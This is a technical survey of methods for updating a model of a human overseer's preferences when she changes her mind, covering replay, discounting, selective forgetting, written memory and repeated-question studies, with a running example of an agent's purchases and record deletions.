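The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer new labels. Ashrafee and colleagues describe the reduction as "orders of magnitude", but they chart labeling relative to full relearning and don't give label counts. A rough calculation suggests that the reduction depends on the buffer's size. When CIFAR-10 changes at the third stage, the model has already been trained on four classes, with 5,000 images each. If full relearning labels all of these images again, it needs 20,000 labels. Refilling needs at most one label per slot, so it uses at most 500 with the small buffer and 5,000 with the large one. Full relearning would then need at least 40 times as many labels as refilling the small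 buffer, but perhaps only four times as many as refilling the large one.

These results carry over only partly to an overseer. The experiments changed the images but kept the right answers the same, since a permuted picture of a cat is still a cat. When an overseer changes her mind about purchases, only her answers change. If each kind of case is treated as a class, a test of how uncertain a fixed network is about the purchases would not detect this change, so the test would have to compare her answers.

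The method also checks a class only when it comes up again. If the overseer changes her mind about deletion and no deletion case arises, the 29 old refusals stay in the buffer and the model keeps replaying them. If the method detected a change that hadn't happened, the system would throw away 29 valid refusals and have one new label a week to replace them. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that replacing a whole class can discard the parts of it that are still valid.

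Gradual change is harder to detect. In a further experiment with real photographs, the researchers trained on pictures from about 2004–2005 and tested on the same classes from about 2012–2014. Their original test for change detected only about half of the changes, so they had to switch to one that compares the images' features. The changes lowered plain replay's accuracy only slightly, from 45.0% to 44.3%. Flushing and refilling raised it to 51.5%, compared with 47.5% for full relearning, but with another replay method, full relearning was more accurate by 6 points.

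### Labels that switch between like and dislike

*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that more closely resembles a change of mind. The experiment simulated a user who likes some types of image and dislikes others. The model saw one type at a time and learned only whether the user liked it, not which type it was. After every three or four steps without a change, the user's judgments of two types the model had already seen switched from "like" to "dislike" or the reverse.

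They compared four ways of managing the buffer. Two of them kept separate stores for liked and disliked images, one holding on to the earliest examples and the other to the newest. A third grouped similar images into clusters, so that the buffer covered every type. The fourth, the reactive subspace buffer, also used clusters but could change their labels. Averaged over five image collections, accuracy as a share of what a network retrained offline achieved was:

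| Method | No preferences change | Preferences switch |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 54% | 56% |
| Keep the earliest examples | 93% | 59% |
| Keep the newest examples | 91% | 79% |
| Clusters with fixed labels | 97% | 71% |
| Clusters that can change label | 98% | 96% |

Keeping the earliest examples raised the score by 39 points over no replay when preferences stayed the same, but by only 3 points when they switched. Keeping the newest examples handled the switches better but lost older types that were still valid. Clusters with fixed labels kept outdated preferences, because new dislikes went into other clusters and left the old "like" cluster in place.

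The reactive buffer solves this by keeping, for each cluster, a window of up to 100 recent labels given to images close to it. If most of them contradict the cluster's label, the whole cluster switches. If they are nearly evenly divided, the cluster splits in two. The method also replays doubtful clusters less often. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of labels for the more and less common answers in the window, the chance of replaying from the cluster is

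$$\tanh\!\left(4\,\frac{c_1-c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right).$$

A window divided 90 to 10 gives a chance of 99.7%, so an overseer's occasional slips would hardly matter. The chance falls to 66% at 60 to 40, and to zero at 50 to 50.

Ashrafee and colleagues criticise this work for reducing change to two labels, and point out that relabelling old images is no use if the images themselves have changed. Neither objection matters much for an overseer who answers yes or no to familiar kinds of case. It matters more that the simulated user made no mistakes and changed her view of an entire type at once, with a large batch of new labels reflecting the change. Spending in the running example produces 60 labels a week, so the method could plausibly follow a change there within a couple of weeks. Deletion produces one a week and would take nearly two years to fill a window of 100. The method also removes clusters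 with fewer than 40 recorded labels, so with these settings it could discard all 29 deletion refusals.

### Letting the model choose what to replay

Some newer methods use the model's current state to choose which old examples to replay. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, replay the ones the model is forgetting. They score each old example by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the update began, and each new example by how much the model still has to learn from it. The highest-scoring examples of either kind go into the next batch.

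The experiments tested the method on language models learning legal text or German. Replay started at zero, because the model had not yet forgotten anything, and rose to between 19% and 32% of each batch by the end. On legal text, a model with 12 billion parameters learned as much as it did with a fixed 10% share of replay and forgot 43% less. This method could help with deletion, since the system would replay old refusals as soon as the model began to forget them, without anyone setting a quota.

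But the loss rises on outdated labels as well as forgotten ones. In the three-weight model from the previous section, learning the new view on purchases raises their approval probability from 12% to 88%. The loss on an old purchase refusal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "refuse", rises by 2.0. The approval probability for deletion also rises, from 12% to 50%, but the loss on an old deletion refusal rises by only 0.57. The method would therefore replay the outdated purchase refusals first and undo the correct part of the update before correcting the estimate for deletion. Thede and colleagues did not have this problem because the general text they replayed was still worth knowing.

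In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the old questions but replace the recorded answers with the model's own. After each task, the model answers a sample of earlier questions, and the system keeps the same number of best answers from each earlier task for replay. One version picks the best answers using each task's scoring rule. Another picks the answers the model was most confident about, so it needs no recorded answers.

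Their main test trained models on eight tasks in sequence. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a replay budget of 1%, the results were:

| Method | Average final accuracy | Average change on earlier tasks | Accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.0 | −13.9 | 61.6 |
| Recorded answers | 62.6 | −4.3 | 65.0 |
| Own answers, chosen by scoring rule | 65.5 | −2.3 | 67.7 |
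| Own answers, chosen by confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 | 59.6 |

At a budget of 10%, replaying the model's own answers still led to less forgetting than replaying recorded answers, with a loss of 0.7 points compared with 1.4, but recorded answers gave a slightly higher final accuracy. When Chen and colleagues deliberately replayed the model's low-scoring answers at the same budget, the loss grew to 3.5 points.

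The last column of the table shows that choosing answers by confidence left the model less accurate than it was with no replay. The model was often confidently wrong on these arithmetic problems, so its wrong answers passed the filter and it was trained on them. An overseer model that replays its own predictions could preserve its mistakes in the same way. If it wrongly predicts that the overseer would approve deleting old invoices, each round of replay adds apparent evidence for that prediction, although she has never said so.

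Self-generated replay does have one advantage when a view changes, which is that outdated answers drop out without anyone having to find them. The first update still replays the model's old prediction that she refuses purchases. But once the model has learned that she approves them, it will generate approvals for the next update. Choosing answers by a scoring rule would lose this advantage if the rule compared them with her old labels.

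### What to do with a doubtful label

A system can delete stored labels that may be out of date, lower their weight, relabel them or return them to the overseer for a new judgment. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly new labels arrive.

Deleting the old spending refusals loses little, because with 60 new labels a week the model can relearn her view within days. Relabelling them as approvals would keep the variety of the 1,740 old purchases, which new labels will take months to match. But it would also create answers she never gave, and these would be wrong for any purchases she still refuses. Either way, storage is cheap, so a system can mark labels as inactive and keep the originals in case it has misjudged the change.

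The same choices are much riskier for record deletion. Removing the 29 refusals leaves the model with little more than its default, and relabelling them as approvals could lead the agent to destroy records based on a guess.

Lowering the weight of each old label separately can't represent the chance that they all went out of date together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the overseer has changed her mind about deletion, and that she answers against her own view one time in ten. Each old refusal then has a $0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 74\%$ chance of matching the answer she would give today. A model that treats the 29 refusals as independent evidence of that strength would compute odds of more than a trillion to one that she still refuses. The real odds are four to one, because a single change of mind would make all 29 labels out of date.

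Asking her deals with all 29 at once. If she refuses one new deletion case, the chance that her view has changed falls from 20% to under 3%. If she approves it, the chance rises to 69%, which justifies a second question but not yet a deletion. A second approval would raise it to 95%. The system can learn more about her view of deletion from one or two questions than from any reweighting of old answers, and it can use the schedule for asking again described earlier to time them.

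## Experiments that simulate a change in a person's preferences

Few records cover one person's views in enough detail to show which ones changed and when, so researchers usually simulate the change. They take recorded or machine-generated preferences, reverse or replace them partway through, and measure how quickly a method adapts. This means they know the right answer at every point, but they also decide how much changes, how much stays the same and how many mistakes the simulated person makes.

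### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues train on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Comparison $i$ records the prompt $x_i$, the preferred response $a_i$, the rejected response $a_i'$ and the time step $t_i$. The model gives each response a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. Training minimises

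$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i)-r(x_i,a_i')\big),$$

where $T$ is the present step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. In an overseer model, $a_i$ would be the answer she gave to a case and $a_i'$ the answer she didn't give. The full method, NS-DPO, has no separate scoring model. It defines a response's score by how much more probable the language model in training makes it than a fixed reference model does, so training changes the chatbot directly.

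For scores that are linear in $d$ features, Son and colleagues bound how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable reward. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$d\,\sqrt{B}\;n^{-1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ is a limit on the total distance the true coefficients move over the whole record. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. With stable preferences, the usual rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and halving takes four times as many. The bound also requires a particular discount factor, $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, so designers have to know $B$ in advance. With four features, 30 weekly steps and $B = 1$, it comes to 0.91 per week.

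The bound requires some comparisons at every time step and some data along every feature, and these conditions are poorly suited to rare kinds of case. An overseer who gives 100 labels a week meets the first condition even if none of them concerns deletion for months, because it counts all comparisons together. The second condition enters through $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest variance along any direction in feature space to the smallest variance in the data, and the bound grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$. If each kind of case has one feature, $\kappa$ in the running example is about $0.60/0.01 = 60$, because spending makes up 60% of the labels and deletion 1%. That makes the bound nearly eight times looser than it would be with equal shares. If there are no deletion labels, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

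The first experiment used artificial preferences with eight coefficients. The coefficients stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97 per step gave more than 80% accuracy on new comparisons. A sliding window worked best at 33 steps, about the length of the final stable stretch. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting preferences.

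This tolerance for different discount factors depends on plentiful data. Each step brought 20 comparisons, so even a factor of 0.5 left a total weight equal to 40 comparisons to estimate eight coefficients. The overseer in the running example gives one deletion label a week, so a weekly factor of 0.5 would leave a total weight equal to only two labels.

For a more realistic change, Son and colleagues used surveys of opinion on global issues. They moved the preferences gradually, over 100 time steps, from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for training without discounting. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference. To make the change large enough, they kept only responses on which the two countries differed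 by at least 20 percentage points, which removed most of the opinions that an update should have preserved.

Son and colleagues also tested an abrupt switch between two automatic preference models, PairRM and ArmoRM, at step 51, 66 or 81. They varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. Discounting made little difference up to 70%, but above that it helped more the later the switch came, improving accuracy by up to about 20 points. This is mostly because discounting gives recent comparisons more weight. After a switch at step 81, the new preferences supply only 20% of the comparisons, but a discount factor of 0.95 per step gives them 65% of the weight.

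At 50% disagreement the change is partial, since half the judgments stay valid. But Son and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for all comparisons, so a gain on the changed half could hide a loss on the unchanged half. The unchanged judgments also made up half the comparisons, whereas the overseer's settled view on deletion accounts for one label in a hundred.

In a third test, the simulated judge first rewarded helpfulness and later safety. Here Son and colleagues set the discount factor from the known change point $t_c$, as

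$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_c}.$$

For a change at step 81, this gives 0.76, and the labels from before the change together keep less than 1% of the total weight. NS-DPO again beat undiscounted training, but this value depends on the date of the change, and a designer doesn't know when an overseer will change her mind. A designer who did know could simply retire the overseer's old labels on that subject. NS-DPO also matched undiscounted training when preferences stayed the same, which is more useful to a designer who doesn't know whether anything has changed.

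### Restoring uncertainty where predictions fail

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy built PEARL to reduce a model's confidence only where its predictions have started to fail. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. At each step the system chooses one of four recorded answers for a user and receives only that user's rating of the chosen answer, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

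A neural network predicts the rating $\mu$ from a description of the user and the answer. Its last hidden layer supplies 128 features $g$, and a matrix $P$ stores the uncertainty along them, as in recursive least squares. For each user, a tracker $\varepsilon$ holds a running average of recent prediction errors, starting at 0.5. Each interaction then goes as follows:

1. **Choose.** The system picks the answer with the highest value of $\mu + 4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{g^\top P g}$. For users it predicts well, $\varepsilon$ is small and it simply takes the highest predicted rating. For users it predicts badly, it also favours answers it is uncertain about.
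2. **Shrink.** After seeing the rating $y$, it reduces the uncertainty along the chosen answer's features, exactly as least squares without forgetting would.
3. **Grow.** If the error $|y-\mu|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is above 0.05, it adds uncertainty along the same features: $P \leftarrow P + 0.01\,(y-\mu)^2\, g g^\top$.
4. **Cap.** It trims $P$ so that no direction becomes more uncertain than it was before any data arrived.
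5. **Track.** It updates the tracker to $0.3\,\varepsilon + 0.7\,|y-\mu|$, which therefore reflects most of a sudden rise in error after a single mistake.

Suppose the features only mark whether an action is a purchase or a deletion, and the model has 30 labels' worth of evidence on each. It predicts that the overseer will refuse a purchase, but she approves it, so the error is 1. The shrink step raises the evidence on purchases to 31 labels' worth, and the grow step then lowers it to about 24. If such surprises continue, the evidence on purchases levels off at about 9.5, while the evidence on deletions stays at 30.

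Response noise can also trigger the grow step. If the person answers against her own view one time in ten, a well-calibrated model assigns approval a probability of 0.1 where she normally refuses. Its error is 0.1 on an ordinary answer and 0.9 on a slip. The tracker never falls below 0.05, and the error on each slip is larger than the average error, so almost every slip lowers the model's confidence. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave yes-or-no feedback to future work.

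The grow step changes the model's confidence but not its predictions. The predictions change when the network retrains on only the latest 2,000 observations, after which the system rebuilds $P$ from the new features. PEARL therefore applies selective forgetting only to its confidence and trains the network on an ordinary sliding window. At 100 labels a week, that window would cover 20 weeks and include about 20 deletion labels, and nothing would stop the network from forgetting them while it learns about purchases.

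PEARL also explores by trying options whose value is uncertain. This does little harm when the option is a mediocre chatbot answer, but an agent that explored this way could delete records to find out whether the overseer minds. An overseer model could instead use the same uncertainty term to decide when to ask her.

### When selective forgetting saves the most

The theoretical case for PEARL is based on how much uncertainty each method must add. Suppose preferences change along $s$ of the $d$ directions in feature space. Discounting all evidence adds uncertainty in every direction. If the model is equally uncertain in all of them, only a fraction $s/d$ of the added uncertainty falls along the changed directions, so uniform discounting must add $d/s$ times as much as a method that adds uncertainty only there. For PEARL's 128 features and an assumed five changed directions, the ratio is about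 25.

The calculation assumes roughly equal uncertainty in every direction and gives the selective method the changed directions in advance. PEARL has to infer them from surprising errors, and it adds uncertainty along all the features of a surprising case. If the overseer refuses a purchase because she distrusts the seller, PEARL's predictions about purchases in general also become less certain.

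Unequal evidence can change the ratio a great deal. At the end of week 29, the variances of the four estimates in the running example are proportional to 1/1,740 for spending, 1/870 for scheduling, 1/261 for data sharing and 1/29 for deletion. Uniform discounting raises every variance by the same percentage, so deletion, which has the largest variance, receives 86% of the added uncertainty. When one view in four changes, the equal-uncertainty formula gives a ratio of 4, but the true ratio is about 70 if the changed view is spending and only 1.16 if it is deletion. In the deletion case, uniform discounting adds little unnecessary uncertainty. Selective forgetting is most valuable when the overseer changes her mind about something common and keeps her views on rare matters.

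### How PEARL performed

To simulate a change, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy first trained the network on part of the data. They then reversed the ratings of half the users, so that those users' favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives average ratings after ten passes through the remaining data. Always choosing the best answer would have scored 0.875.

| Method | Half the users reversed | No change |
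|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Resetting all confidence when errors run high | 0.621 | – |
| PEARL without the grow step | 0.616 | – |
| Discounting all confidence by 0.999 per step | 0.614 | – |
| Greedy: always choosing the highest prediction | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| Discounting all confidence by 0.99 per step | 0.581 | – |
| Best of three sliding windows | 0.560 | – |
| Random choice | 0.542 | 0.554 |
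| No updates after initial training | 0.541 | 0.664 |

PEARL had a clear lead after the reversal and lost almost nothing when preferences were stable, where its difference of 0.003 from greedy choice could be due to chance. Removing the grow step worsened its result by 0.025, so selective forgetting accounts for more than half of its lead over greedy choice.

The comparison with uniform forgetting is harder to apply to one overseer because all the users shared one window. The best window held 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user, whereas 1,000 labels from one overseer would cover ten weeks of her answers. A discount factor of 0.99 leaves at most 100 interactions' worth of evidence to cover 128 features and well over a thousand people.

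The ten passes also let PEARL learn repeatedly from the same cases and recorded ratings, as if each user answered the same question several times and never contradicted herself, which a real overseer would not do. On the first pass, greedy choice led PEARL by 0.013 with a quarter of the users reversed. PEARL led by 0.004 with half reversed, which could be chance, and by 0.047 with three quarters reversed. A system given each case once would therefore benefit from PEARL early on only if the change was very widespread.

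The grow step contributed much less when the change was smaller or slower. When a quarter of the users had their ratings reversed, it added 0.002 after ten passes. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tried a gradual change, blending the old ratings of three quarters of the users into the reversed ones over three passes. In that test, PEARL finished 0.036 ahead of greedy choice, but only 0.002 ahead of the version without the grow step.

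The reversal inverts every rating that an affected user gives, while the other users keep their preferences. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate PEARL with a user who changes her mind about long answers and still wants factual ones, but the PRISM test includes no such user. They find that prediction errors after the reversal were larger for users who said they cared about helpfulness, fluency or factual accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.18. These weak correlations suggest which users were hardest to relearn, but they can't show that only some of a user's tastes changed, because the reversal changed all of them.

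The users whose preferences did not change are the closest match here to the overseer's settled views, and PEARL seems to have served them worse than greedy choice did. In one breakdown, the average shortfall from the best available answer was 0.227 with PEARL and 0.355 with greedy choice for users whose preferences reversed, but 0.240 and 0.190 for the others. Elsewhere the paper describes the methods as performing similarly for unchanged users, but only this breakdown agrees with the overall averages in the table. A likely reason for the difference is that all users share one network and one uncertainty matrix, so learning about one user affects predictions and exploration for another. Judgments about spending and deletion would share them in the same way.

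### Keeping the model of the user in writing

PAHF, a system built by Liang and colleagues, keeps written notes on what the user wants and changes them when she changes her mind, instead of retraining a network. Each note is a short sentence, such as one recording that a user likes herbal tea in the morning. Before acting, the agent searches the notes for relevant ones. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user one question. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it, and a language model extracts any new preference from the correction. If an existing note is similar enough to the new preference, the language model merges the two into a note that replaces the old one. Otherwise the agent adds a new note.

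Liang and colleagues prove that questions before acting can't replace corrections afterwards. Suppose the user changes her mind once in $T$ rounds, at a time that is equally likely to be any round, and that the agent is never uncertain enough to ask. Without corrections, it receives the same information whenever the change happens, so its actions can't depend on the date. At round $t$, the chance that she has already changed is $t/T$. Keeping to the old action is wrong with that probability, and switching to the new one is wrong with probability $1-t/T$. Even with the better choice at every round, the expected number of mistakes is at least about

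$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\left(\frac{t}{T},\,1-\frac{t}{T}\right) \approx \frac{T}{4},$$

or 25 in 100 rounds. An agent that learns from corrections makes at most one mistake per change, provided that the user corrects every mistake and that each correction identifies the right action.

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't allow for change. An agent that expected one change at an unknown date would be very unsure near the middle of the run. Those rounds would be ambiguous by the paper's definition, and the agent could ask. The result therefore applies to an agent that writes down a preference and trusts it indefinitely, but not to a model whose uncertainty grows with time, like the random walk described earlier.

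For deletion, even one mistake per change in preference is too many. If the overseer used to approve deletions but no longer does, her correction will come after the records are gone. The assistant can rely on corrections for purchases she can return or meetings she can move, but it should ask her before taking an irreversible action, even if the notes seem clear.

The experiments had four phases. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, met the same situations again after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. One set of tasks involved fetching and storing household objects for 40 simulated users, and the other involved shopping for 20. GPT-4o ran the agent and played the users, with fixed rules judging the purchases. The success rates, in percent, were:

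| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The household results fit the theory. After the change, the agent that only asked did worse than the one with no memory, because it kept acting on outdated notes and rarely saw a reason to ask. The four agents ranked in the same order when GPT-4.1 ran them. In shopping, however, the agent that only asked scored much higher after the change than before, and its score was twice that of the agent with no memory. Liang and colleagues redrew the shopping preferences at random, so some old notes probably stayed correct, but that can't explain why the score rose. All three agents with memory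 improved between the two shopping tests, so the second may have been easier for them.

Liang and colleagues changed the household users completely by inverting the reasoning behind each preference. Someone who drank herbal tea when drowsy, in order to rest, now wanted an energy drink. The simulated users also announced the change. One tells the agent that she has "completely flipped" her preferences and now wants coffee. A real overseer may refuse a purchase without explanation, and the agent then has to work out whether she has changed her view, dislikes this seller or clicked the wrong button. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

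### How written memory goes wrong

Written notes avoid the main cause of catastrophic forgetting because each note is a separate piece of text. Replacing the note on purchases does not change the note on deletion. The overseer can also read and correct the notes herself. But the agent still has to recognise that a note is out of date, replace the right part of it and stop using the old version.

Adding new notes without removing old ones can be worse than having no memory. In a test where users' preferences reversed completely, *TEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 13.8% for an agent that only added notes and 83.7% for one with no memory. An old note stays on topic after it stops being true, so a relevance search keeps retrieving it. Giving the latest note priority helped, but the agent still did worse than the one with no memory. The paper's own method tests new notes before adopting them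 and revokes old ones. It performed about as well as no memory, which is the most that could be expected after a complete reversal. An agent that used the same tests but gave the latest note priority instead of revoking old ones scored 24 points lower than the full method in the phase with the complete reversal.

An agent can store new evidence without recognising that a preference has changed. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who first preferred familiar, predictable outings and later mentioned exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. The system stored and retrieved both statements but never marked the first as outdated. When the user asked about tickets for a six-hour tour with a fixed timetable, its advice still relied on the old preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also reports that an old memory can affect the answer even when the agent recognises the newer one.

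Rewriting a note can also remove something that is still true. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the agent's summary said that a user liked herbal tea but preferred iced tea when thirsty. After she switched from herbal tea to coffee, the summary mentioned only coffee. The iced tea preference may have survived elsewhere in the notes, but if it didn't, the agent forgot a preference that still held. Similarly, if an overseer's notes said that she refuses purchases and also refuses deletions without a backup, merging them with a new approval could erase a refusal that still holds.

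*DyadMem* (2026) tries to avoid losing information that still holds by instructing the language model that maintains the notes to delete as little as possible. When the model replaces a note, it must carry every part that is still true into a replacement. It must also keep the date on which the user first disclosed a state, because otherwise each rewrite could make a two-year-old view look recent, and a system that weights notes by age would give it too much weight.

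*HabitusMem* (2026) keeps the raw record of past interactions. When the record or the request changes, a language model rewrites the memory from scratch, separating lasting preferences from one-off instructions and withdrawn preferences. A mistake in one version therefore doesn't carry over into the next, although the model could make the same mistake again.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes a user whose preferences change only in part. The user stops wanting spicy food and pork and starts wanting Cantonese dishes and durian, but still insists on restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. An agent that kept an evolving summary crossed out the old tastes, added the new ones and retained the two requirements, even when the current request didn't involve them. An agent that searched the raw records did consistently worse for this user because outdated entries crowded out current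 ones. This is only one user's history, but it tests whether an agent can update some preferences while keeping others, as an overseer model needs to do.

A note such as "the overseer refuses deletions" doesn't record how many answers support it, how old they are or whether any contradicted it. The earlier calculations of when to ask again use all three. An agent with written memory should therefore keep the dated labels behind each note, which also lets it restore a note it revoked by mistake.

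### Editing one region of preferences

*RAIE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that recommend films or restaurants. The method keeps preferences separate, as written notes do, but stores them in the trained weights of a neural network. It converts short stretches of users' histories into vectors and clusters them into regions of similar taste. Each region has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the main model stays fixed.

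When new history arrives, the method finds the most similar region. If the match is clear, it moves the region's centre slightly towards the new data and adjusts its boundary. If two regions match almost equally well, it expands the better match. If none matches well, it sets the data aside until there is enough to form new regions. It then trains each region's adapter on that region's old and new data, and makes predictions with the closest region's adapter.

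Zeng and colleagues tested this on real records, split by time, from the film site MovieLens and the review site Yelp. Their measure was how often the next item a user chose appeared among the top ten recommendations. With one language-model recommender on MovieLens, the results were:

| Update | Earlier choices | Later choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| One adapter for everything | 11.1% | 8.8% |
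| One adapter, with replay | 26.8% | 8.9% |
| RAIE | 27.7% | 9.4% |

A single adapter improved predictions of later choices but lost more than half the accuracy on earlier ones. Replay recovered that loss, and RAIE added a little more. Across four recommenders and two datasets, RAIE was best on later choices in seven of eight comparisons but on earlier choices in only four. Like the usual forgetting measures, the score on earlier choices is higher when a model predicts tastes that a user may have dropped.

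A designer could give spending and deletion separate adapters, so that training on purchases would not change the deletion adapter. But RAIE forms its regions from the histories of all users together, and it worked best with three regions on MovieLens and five on Yelp. Regions this broad might not separate deletion from other routine office work.

The method also cannot detect a reversal. It chooses a region by what the history contains, so an overseer's new approvals of purchases would go to the same region as her old refusals, and the adapter would train on both. Zeng and colleagues give the original data a mixing ratio of 0.7. If this means that old labels make up 70% of the training examples, the model would predict about a 30% chance that she approves a purchase, however consistently she now approves them. RAIE limits how far an update spreads, but within the affected region it still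 needs recency weighting or some way to remove stale labels.

### How far simulated changes carry over to an overseer

Simulations are useful for exposing mechanisms that fail. Liang and colleagues used the same requests and products in their shopping tasks before and after the change, and changed only the right answers, so an agent's new errors had to come from its outdated memory. Agents that rely on old notes indefinitely, or that never remove them, would have the same trouble with a real person. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations between people and language models, also reports that current models struggle when preferences drift.

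The size of an improvement is much less likely to carry over. A complete reversal favours methods that forget quickly, because no old label is worth keeping. Suppose designers compare training on week 30 alone with training on all labels equally, using a model that follows the majority within each kind of case. If the overseer slips one time in ten, the chances that each model is right about deletion at the end of week 30 are:

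| Training data | Every view reverses | Only the view on spending changes |
|---|---|---|
| Week 30 alone | 90% | 90% |
| All labels equally | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

A test that reverses all of her preferences would favour training on week 30 alone. When only her view on spending has changed, that is the riskier choice for deletion.

Simulated people are also too consistent. Suppose an overseer gives one label a week on some subject for two years, makes a mistake one time in ten and changes her mind once. An agent that rewrites its note after every contradiction would be right in most of these simulations, but with her it would make about ten false changes and one genuine one. The survey data that Son and colleagues used contain disagreement only between people in the same country. A country can split 60 to 40 on a question even if each person would give the same answer every time.

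Designers could build a more demanding test from the same materials. They could reverse a user's judgments on one subject and leave the rest alone, add slips at a realistic rate, keep rare subjects rare, and let the user change without announcing it. Each case would come up once, and designers would compare the old and new models' scores on each subject. They would need repeated answers from real people to set the rates of slips and genuine shifts and to decide which judgments should change together.

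## Studies that ask the same people the same questions again

When an overseer approves a deletion after refusing 29 others, she may have changed her mind, she may have made a mistake, or the new case may differ from the old ones in a way that matters to her. Asking her about an identical case rules out the last possibility, but two answers still aren't enough to tell a mistake from a change of mind.

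A third answer can help distinguish a change of view from random error. Suppose she is against a deletion throughout, and each answer independently goes against her view with probability $e$. Her first two answers are as likely to be "refuse, approve" as "approve, refuse", with probability $e(1-e)$ each. Her third answer will probably be "refuse" either way, which matches her second answer only in the latter case. Across both orders, the third answer matches the second exactly half the time, whatever the value of $e$. After a genuine shift, it would match far more often. Designers can therefore ask three times and, when the second answer differs from the first, count how often the third matches the second.

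### The same kidney dilemmas over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to 20 times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their first study, the patients differed in life expectancy after the transplant, number of children, drinking and past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

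Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeat. They recruited 30 people online for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions (19 and 52 people).

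They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable.

| Repeated case | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy cases, both studies | 99% or more | about 99% |
| First study, harder case 1 | 92% | 95.3% |
| First study, harder case 2 | 92% | 93.9% |
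| First study, harder case 3 | 59% | 89.7% |
| Second study, harder case 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second study, harder case 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
| Second study, harder case 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

People were less consistent on the cases they disagreed about. On the three hardest cases, they went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time.

A stability of 86% means that two answers to one of the hardest cases would differ about one time in five, allowing for the spread between people, rather than 14% of the time. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, rather than 50%, because one side would usually come up more often by luck.

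People varied widely in how consistently they answered. On each hard case in the second study, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four scored below 60%, no better than a coin flip. Only 5 of the 52 were fully consistent on all six cases. An average noise rate would be wrong for most overseers, so designers would have to measure the individual overseer's rate.

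Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations for inconsistent answers. The best supported was that some cases were close calls. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact and used the weights to score the two patients in each case. On the hard cases, people whose two scores were further apart gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because a person's mixed answers to a case also bring its two estimated scores closer together. Haste was not the cause, since answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer. On one hard case, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of facts to weigh didn't explain much either, because one easy pair of patients differed on all five facts, just as the hard pairs did.

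The stability score doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it can't distinguish noise from a shift. A person who chose patient A eight times and then patient B twice scores the same 80% as one whose two B answers came at random points. Two B answers placed at random among ten would both come last only one time in 45, so that pattern would be some evidence of a shift.

A further analysis has a similar weakness. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed on 88.6%. The researchers take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided from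 one session to the next. But the imaginary person made no random mistakes, and such mistakes alone would also make the session models disagree. For an overseer model, 60 labels from one sitting are a poor basis for retraining, because even with a perfectly consistent person, two such models disagreed on more than a tenth of pairs.

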